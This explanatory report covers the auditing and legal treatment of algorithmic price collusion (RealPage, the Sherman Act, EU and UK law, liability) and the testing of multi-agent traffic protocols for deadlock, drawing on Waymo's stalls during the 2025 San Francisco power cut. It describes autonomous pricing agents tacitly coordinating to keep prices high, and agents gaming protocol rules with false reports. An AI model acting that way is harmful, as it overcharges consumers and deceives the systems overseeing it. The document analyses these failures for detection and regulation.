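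The audit also depends on how much the seller would have sold at other prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* therefore required every permitted price to have some chance of being used in every round, so a shop that never charged $13 couldn't pass. The newer version lets such a shop pass, but it fills gaps in the data with the assumptions least favourable to the seller. It still needs a lot of data, so it is better suited to online markets with frequent sales. A shop that changes prices once a day and tries each alternative 1% of the time will test each one fewer than four times a year on average.

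Some honest sellers will fail a test based on regret. For example, a shop that always adds 50% to its costs may have high regret without colluding with anyone. Hartline and colleagues reply that a seller using pricing software to maximise profit has little reason to choose a program that doesn't optimise. This is plausible for a large online retailer but less so for a small shop that bought a simple tool.

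An authority that can examine the pricing program itself has more evidence than past prices alone. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, analyse how a program responds to each situation and expect this to make collusion easier to detect. Harrington has proposed inspecting programs' code and testing how they respond to chosen inputs. A program that responds to every price cut with a long price war would be suspicious even if no rival had ever cut its price.

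### American law and shared pricing software

High prices alone aren't illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts require evidence of an agreement. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) points out that autonomous programs therefore don't breach the Act when they collude tacitly. Enforcement has focused on software that pools competitors' data.

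The main case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued it in 2024, alleging that competing landlords used the software to share confidential data and align their rents. Under a settlement announced in November 2025, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, RealPage must:

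- stop using competitors' confidential data when it calculates rents
- train its models only on confidential data that is at least 12 months old
- avoid models that estimate the effect of location for any area smaller than a state
- remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices.

A monitor will oversee RealPage for three years under its settlement with the Justice Department, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025). A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage didn't have to admit wrongdoing. Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* quotes a critic who called the settlement "a green light" for algorithmic price-fixing.

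The first of these terms comes close to a hard limit, because software can't use data it doesn't receive. Its strength depends on which data counts as confidential. The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), which settles claims against one of the landlords, defines this broadly to cover property-specific data that could reasonably reveal current or future rents, supply or demand, even when combined with other properties' data. But under a later settlement text from the U.S. Department of Justice, charging a subscription for information doesn't by itself make it non-public. Landlords may therefore still be able to buy detailed data about one another.

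Renters brought a separate class action. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that 41 landlords and property managers agreed to pay $359.9 million in a settlement that a judge approved in October 2026. They deny wrongdoing, and the case against RealPage continues.

That sum may be too small to deter others. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that pricing algorithms had cost American renters $3.8 billion in 2023. If that is roughly right, the landlords will pay less than a tenth of one year's overcharge to settle claims covering about seven years. The estimate depends on assumptions about what rents would have been without the software, and the landlords also had to pay legal costs and other settlements.

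Using the same software as a competitor isn't enough to prove an agreement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The hotels weren't accused of pooling confidential data through it, and nothing required them to accept its recommendations.

Several states have passed laws aimed at shared pricing software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry and covers any pricing method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data. It bans using or distributing such a method as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it bans coercing someone to adopt the price the method recommends. It also makes it harder to get a lawsuit dismissed early. Because the law requires a conspiracy or coercion, it doesn't cover two independent programs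 that learn to keep prices high.

Section 340-b of New York's General Business Law, which took effect in December 2025, covers only residential rents. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses data from several landlords. The ban covers historical as well as current data, so software that satisfies the federal settlement by training on year-old data may still be illegal in New York. Connecticut's House Bill 8002, in force since January 2026, also bans using revenue-management software to set residential rents.

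### European and British law

Article 101 of the European Union's founding treaty prohibits agreements between competitors and "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. Companies may watch one another's prices and adapt to them independently, so tacit collusion alone isn't a breach.

In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the Court of Justice considered how little contact is enough for collusion. The operator of a booking system used by Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a message announcing a cap on online discounts, then changed the software to apply it. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves from the cap, for example by objecting. It also held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it.

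The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors add that a company is responsible for its pricing algorithm and can't escape liability by blaming the software. This prevents companies from using a program to hide an agreement, but it doesn't mean that algorithms learning independently have made one.

Britain's Competition Act 1998 contains a similar prohibition. In 2016, the Competition and Markets Authority fined Trod, an online poster seller, £163,371 for agreeing with a rival not to undercut each other on Amazon. People at the two companies had made the agreement themselves and used repricing software to carry it out.

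The British authority has another power that suits tacit collusion better. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, it can investigate a whole market and order changes if features of that market harm competition, even if no company has broken the law. It could, for example, restrict what data pricing programs receive. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* supports this kind of remedy, because collusion in its simulations depended strongly on the information the programs used to set prices. Such an order changes future behaviour without imposing fines for past prices.

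### Who is liable when nobody agreed

Suppose two shops buy pricing agents from different vendors and tell them only to maximise profit. The agents use public prices, never exchange messages and learn to keep the price at $10. Under the American and European rules described above, probably nobody is liable. The owners are responsible for what their agents do, but nothing the agents did is illegal.

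There is a good case for holding the owners liable anyway. They keep the extra profit, write the instructions, and can change the agent or switch it off. Garra's results suggest that one sentence in a prompt can determine whether prices end up above the competitive level. However, a small shop may not be able to tell whether prices rose because of collusion or higher costs, and liability for high prices alone would punish sellers that merely followed the market.

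Vendors are often better placed to find the problem because they can test copies of an agent against each other before selling it, and they can see whether many customers' prices rise together. But a vendor doesn't control each customer's prompt, and it may never see what happens when its agent interacts with a competitor's.

A possible compromise is to warn owners first. An owner whose agent fails an audit would have a fixed period to explain its costs or change the agent, and would owe damages for overcharges after that period ends. Vendors would have to test their products and keep records for the auditor. Owners could still keep profits made before the warning, so the authority would have to audit often enough to keep those profits small.

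A marketplace can adopt such a rule in its contracts without waiting for legislation. It should tie every agent to an identified owner and take a deposit. Otherwise, an owner facing a fine could abandon the account and return with the same program under another name.

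## Testing a protocol and recovering when it fails

Audits and deposits deal with agents after they have done harm. A designer can find many failures by testing the protocol before release. For the failures that remain, the designer should decide in advance how stuck agents will get moving again.

### Small models, then crowded roads

The first test is model checking, in which a program explores every state that a simplified version of the system can reach. If it finds a state from which no agent can move, it reports a deadlock and lists the steps that led there. It can also find starvation, in which an agent waits forever. A small model has a limited number of states, so any endless run must revisit one, and the program looks for a loop in which the same agent is always waiting.

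At the crossroads where each car yields to the car on its right, each of the four approaches either has a car or is empty. Of the 16 possible starting patterns, only the one with four cars ends in deadlock. A model checker finds this deadlock immediately if the model allows four cars. The model should therefore include at least enough agents to form the smallest possible loop in which each agent waits for the next.

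Larger models soon become unmanageable. If each car can be absent, waiting, crossing or gone, four cars have 256 combinations of states and ten have about a million. Including messages also increases the number, and four cars have about a million combinations if each may have a message in transit to each of the others.

For larger systems, the designer has to simulate a sample of runs and increase the traffic in steps. Suppose each approach to the crossroads has a car 10% of the time, independently of the others. All four approaches have cars in only 1 encounter in 10,000. The proportion rises to 1 in 16 if each has a car 50% of the time, and to about 2 in 3 at 90%. A designer who tested only in light traffic would probably never see the deadlock.

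Deadlock is hard to tell from congestion in heavy traffic because cars stand still in both. One solution is to stop letting cars in near the end of each test run. If the junction still doesn't empty, it is deadlocked rather than congested. This method misses starvation, though, because a car still waiting on a side road gets its gap as soon as the main road clears. The designer should therefore also measure waiting times while traffic is still arriving.

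### Rule-breakers, lost messages and cheats

The next test adds agents that ignore the rules. If 5% of cars are rule-breakers, 19% of four-car encounters include at least one, but only 1.4% include two or more. Randomly mixed traffic would therefore rarely show what happens when rule-breakers meet, so the designer should set their number in each encounter directly, from none to all four. The test should also include different kinds of rule-breaking. At the crossroads that Pruekprasert and colleagues simulated, a driver who always claimed priority did no harm, but some who behaved at random caused collisions.

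The designer can test the effects of lost messages more systematically. If a crossing takes 12 messages, the designer can remove each one in turn in 12 runs, and every pair in another 66. Some runs should deliver a broadcast to one car but not another, since a single faulty receiver caused a collision in the earlier example. Others should cut off all communication for several minutes, as a power cut might. The cars should stay safe while messages are missing and start moving again when communication resumes.

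The designer can test whether agents can exploit the rules by replacing one honest agent with a program that learns which behaviour benefits it most. The program might report a false arrival time or reserve slots it doesn't need. A penalty has to outweigh what the program gains over behaving honestly.

The designer should then let every agent learn in this way and record the worst outcome they settle on. Agents may reach different equilibria from different starting points, so the designer needs to run the test many times. If 2% of starting points lead to a bad equilibrium, 100 runs have a 13% chance of missing it. Varying several settings in one experiment, as Rawat did with auctions, shows which conditions a result depends on.

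### Two companies' cars at one crossroads

Two protocols that each work well alone can fail when used together. Suppose one company's cars cross in order of arrival and another company's cars yield to any car on their right. A car arrives from the south, and a moment later another arrives from the east, on the first car's right. If the first car yields to the right and the second follows order of arrival, each waits for the other. If the rules are swapped, both cars enter the intersection and may collide.

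- If the southern car goes by arrival and the eastern car yields to the right, both go. The southern car arrived first, and the eastern car has nobody on its right.
- If the companies are the other way round, both wait. The southern car yields to the car on its right, and the eastern car yields to the one that arrived first.

The first pairing risks a collision and the second causes a deadlock, but either rule would have handled these two cars safely if both had followed it.

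Testing every combination of companies' software takes a lot of work. Six companies form 15 pairs, and there are 1,296 ways to assign their software to the four approaches of a crossroads. Companies would have to repeat the tests after each software update, because an update can change the results. They may also refuse to show competitors their code. A road authority could let each company connect its software to a shared simulator, which would show how the cars behave without revealing the code.

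### What to measure

No single measure captures all of these failures.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock rate | Deadlocks divided by encounters | Agents that keep acting without making progress |
| Longest wait | The longest time any agent waited, including agents still waiting at the end | Waits that would have continued after the run ended |
| Throughput | Agents that finish per hour | One road that never gets a turn |
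| Fairness | Average and longest waits for each road and each company | Long waits that everyone shares equally |
| Worst equilibrium found | Total cost of the worst outcome that self-interested agents settle on, divided by the lowest possible cost | Equilibria that the search didn't reach |

Average waiting times are especially misleading. If 90 cars wait 4 seconds each and 10 cars from a side road wait 64 seconds each, the average is only 10 seconds. The average looks even better if the designer counts only finished trips, because that excludes cars that never cross.

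### What clean runs prove

A test with no failures doesn't show that failures are impossible. If each run has a probability p of ending in deadlock, the probability that n independent runs are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If n independent test runs produce no deadlocks, the 95% upper bound on the deadlock rate is the rate at which n runs would have a 5% chance of producing none. At any higher rate, that chance would be below 5%. For more than about 30 runs, the bound is close to 3/n. Researchers often report a two-sided 95% interval instead, whose upper end is slightly higher.

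| Clean runs | Upper bound on the deadlock rate | Upper end of a two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 16% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.13% |

Several of the best results in *DPBench* are based on only 20 runs without a failure. Showing that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 3,800 by the two-sided method.

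Even a deadlock rate of 1 in 1,000 encounters may be too high, because a junction with 10,000 encounters a day could have ten deadlocks a day. Showing that the junction would have fewer than one a year takes about 11 million encounters without a deadlock, which is practical only in simulation.

These figures assume that the runs are independent, and they apply only to the mix of conditions tested. In the light traffic described above, 3,000 runs would have a 74% chance of missing the four-car deadlock, but a single run with a car on every approach would expose it.

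If one of the runs ends in deadlock, the designer needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same bound of 1 in 1,000. If the designer repairs the protocol, the count starts again from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different protocol.

### Detecting a stall and choosing who backs off

The simplest way to detect a stall is a timeout, which raises an alarm when an agent has made no progress for a set time. It also flags cars waiting in an ordinary queue, so the alarm should start a search that follows the arrows of the wait-for graph from the stalled agent.

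- If the arrows form a loop, one of the agents in it has to back off.
- If they end at an agent that is stuck for its own reasons, such as a car with a flat tyre, that agent needs help.
- If they end at an agent that is moving, the rest are in a queue and should keep waiting.

The best agent to back off is the one in the loop that can do so safely with the least disruption. For software, this may be the agent with the least work to undo. For vehicles, the main constraint is space. If several cars block one another in a dead end, the last one in usually has to leave first, whatever its priority.

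Agents that back off should wait a random time before they try again, so that they don't retry together. A common method is to double the range of possible delays after each failure. If two agents choose from two time slots, then four, then eight, the chance that they pick the same slot all three times is 1 in 64.

### When the fallback is a person

If the automatic methods fail, the system should ask a person for help. This works when agents get stuck one at a time, but a single event can leave hundreds of them needing help at once.

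Suppose a company has 20 remote staff who each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so they can handle 40 a minute. If 50 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. Five more staff would have stopped the backlog from growing. Random delays wouldn't have helped, because they spread requests out without reducing their number.

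The order in which staff answer also matters. If ten cars are stuck in a line and all ask for help, the nine at the back may only need the first one to move. Staff who answer in random order will take an average of 2 minutes 45 seconds to finish helping the front car, compared with 30 seconds if they start with it. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that when robotaxis block other robotaxis, certain cars may have to move first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

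A car also needs a safe course of action if nobody answers. Engineers class a car as level 4 if it can reach a safe state without human help, and as level 3 if it relies on a person who is ready to take over. According to Smith, a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, is arguably level 3.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send requests for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog that delayed replies and added to congestion.

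The company initially withheld the number of stalled cars. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that its representative cited trade secrets at a hearing in January. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, a fuller account:

1. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them at first.
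2. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and replies slowed. Some cars stayed at dark junctions while they waited.
3. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up efforts to park its cars or return them to depots.
4. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the state's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself.

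Waymo's own account therefore confirms that requests for confirmation overloaded the fallback, but it doesn't say how many requests there were, how long cars waited for replies or how many staff were on duty. The county transportation authority reports that at a hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car (SFCTA, 2026).

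Overload after 5 p.m. also can't explain every problem. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's emergency services, describes a fire crew that reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. Waymo's claim about the early hours covers only dark signals, so both accounts may be true.

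Poor connectivity may have added to the delay. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and LightSource quotes a Waymo spokesperson who blamed local connectivity for some of the late confirmations. Waymo's later filing attributes the delay only to the number of requests.

Waymo's emergency hotline for first responders was also slow. SFMTA counts 31 calls to it from city dispatchers, totaling more than two and a half hours. One person spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building.

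This wasn't strictly a deadlock, because the cars were waiting for staff but the staff weren't waiting for the cars. A deadlock could have formed later, for example if a recovery truck had got stuck behind the cars it had come to collect. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who called the incident an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

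Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as without power, which lets every car there ask for help less often. That is probably more useful than hiring staff to answer the same question hundreds of times, although only another large power cut would test it fully.

### Standoffs, stalls and ordinary jams

Press reports often describe very different failures as robotaxis getting "stuck". Some involve cars blocking one another, some involve a single car, and others result mostly from heavy traffic.

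The Miami Beach standoff is the closest to mutual blocking, because the video shows two cars that both seem to be waiting to turn. But it doesn't show how the standoff began, so one car may have been waiting for the other, or each may have been reacting to something out of frame.

In Atlanta, a dozen or more Waymo cars piled up in a cul-de-sac after residents put up a sign to slow them down, according to BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta*, which relies on a CBS News report. This could have become a deadlock, because cars at the closed end can't leave until those behind them back out, and those behind may be waiting for the cars in front to move. The report doesn't establish which car was waiting for which. Backing cars out would clear such a jam, and limiting how many cars the company sends down one street would prevent it.

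In two other cases, cars got stuck on their own, and a better right-of-way rule would not have prevented either. Miami New Times describes a Waymo car that reached the edge of its service area on a motorway ramp and stopped diagonally across the lane. The rider was trapped for 45 minutes, and a tow truck eventually removed the car. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo cars stopped in flooded streets in San Francisco in November 2026 and that the company paused its service there.

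A stall can spread without forming a loop. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) quotes the president of the firefighters' union, who has seen long lines of Waymo cars stop when the first one doesn't know what to do. Moving the first car would free the others.

Crowds make it even harder to diagnose a failure. On July 4, 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours. In a letter that KQED quotes, the mayor says Waymo cars first struggled with growing traffic and later stopped in travel lanes. Congestion may have started the problem, but the stopped cars then made it worse.

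When a junction is blocked, the last resort is often a police officer directing traffic by hand, which works only if the cars obey. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports a software recall in November 2026 over problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions. A designer should therefore test whether agents follow directions from a person who steps in to clear a blockage.

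### What California requires

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, adopted new rules in April 2026. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, companies that run driverless cars have had to certify since July 2026 that:

- staff who know the car's situation answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds
- emergency officials near a car can reach remote staff through its voice link within 30 seconds
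- remote staff can immobilise the car, move it as an official directs or let the official move it
- the company will order its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message.

These rules address the slow hotline, but the 30-second limits cover only answering a call, and the two-minute limit covers only issuing the company's order. None of them limits how long the cars take to leave and clear the road, so a company could meet all three and still block an ambulance for several minutes.

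Before the new rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It can now also limit a company's fleet size, area or hours, or require a person in the car. In November 2026 it used such a restriction to bar Waymo from freeways because of incidents in construction zones, not stalls. In one of those incidents, three Waymo cars entered the same closed section of road, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Police can also report traffic violations by driverless cars to the manufacturer, but the rules set no penalty for those violations, according to the California State Assembly.

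Companies must also report immobilisations. The DMV counts a stop as an immobilisation if a driverless car can't continue in an active traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely. Each report must include how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked emergency vehicles and whether several of the company's cars were immobilised at once. Reporting simultaneous immobilisations should make group failures easier to find, although the required details don't include which car was waiting for which.

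The definition would exclude more than 96% of the long stops that Waymo counted during the power cut, however long they lasted, because the car eventually drove on by itself. The Public Utilities Commission's measure includes them because it counts stops of at least two minutes in which a car needs outside help. But SFMTA complains that the city can't see the detailed reports because Waymo claims they are confidential. Neither measure would include the standoff in the Miami Beach video.

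San Francisco wants the state to go further and require emergency plans that companies test with local agencies, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. For now, the best-defined test is a minimum distance. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists a minimum of 50,000 miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars. If a car drove that far without a deadlock, its true deadlock rate could still be as high as 1 in about 17,000 miles. At that rate, the 61.5 million miles that Waymo drove in California between 2023 and September 2025 would include about 3,700 deadlocks.

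### What incident counts leave out

Converting a count of incidents into a rate requires a matching measure of exposure, meaning how often such an incident could have happened. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents with driverless cars on the afternoon and evening of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The increase is too large to ignore, but the agency had no mileage figures for the cars on either day. It also thinks its count is too low, because staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork.

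Reports of a failure can confuse the number of vehicles with the number of stops. SFCTA writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled during the power cut, but Waymo had only 829 in the area. The larger figure is the number of stops, about two per car.

Dividing the 1,593 long stops by the 7,000 dark signals, which gives 23%, doesn't show how often cars got stuck at them. Waymo notes that not all of the stops had to do with dark signals and that some may have been caused by ordinary congestion, for example. Some cars may also have stopped more than once at the same signal. A useful rate would require the number of long stops at dark signals and the number of times cars approached one. A comparison with human drivers would require the same two numbers for them.

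The new DMV rules require companies to report miles travelled. Mileage is a reasonable basis for comparing rates of single-car stalls, but it is less suitable for mutual blocking, which depends on how often driverless cars meet. If a company doubles its fleet in the same area and each car drives as far as before, total mileage doubles but meetings between its cars roughly quadruple. Deadlocks per mile would then double even if each meeting were no more likely to end in deadlock. To tell whether a protocol is getting worse, a regulator would need to know how many times driverless cars met at junctions, and which companies' cars they were.
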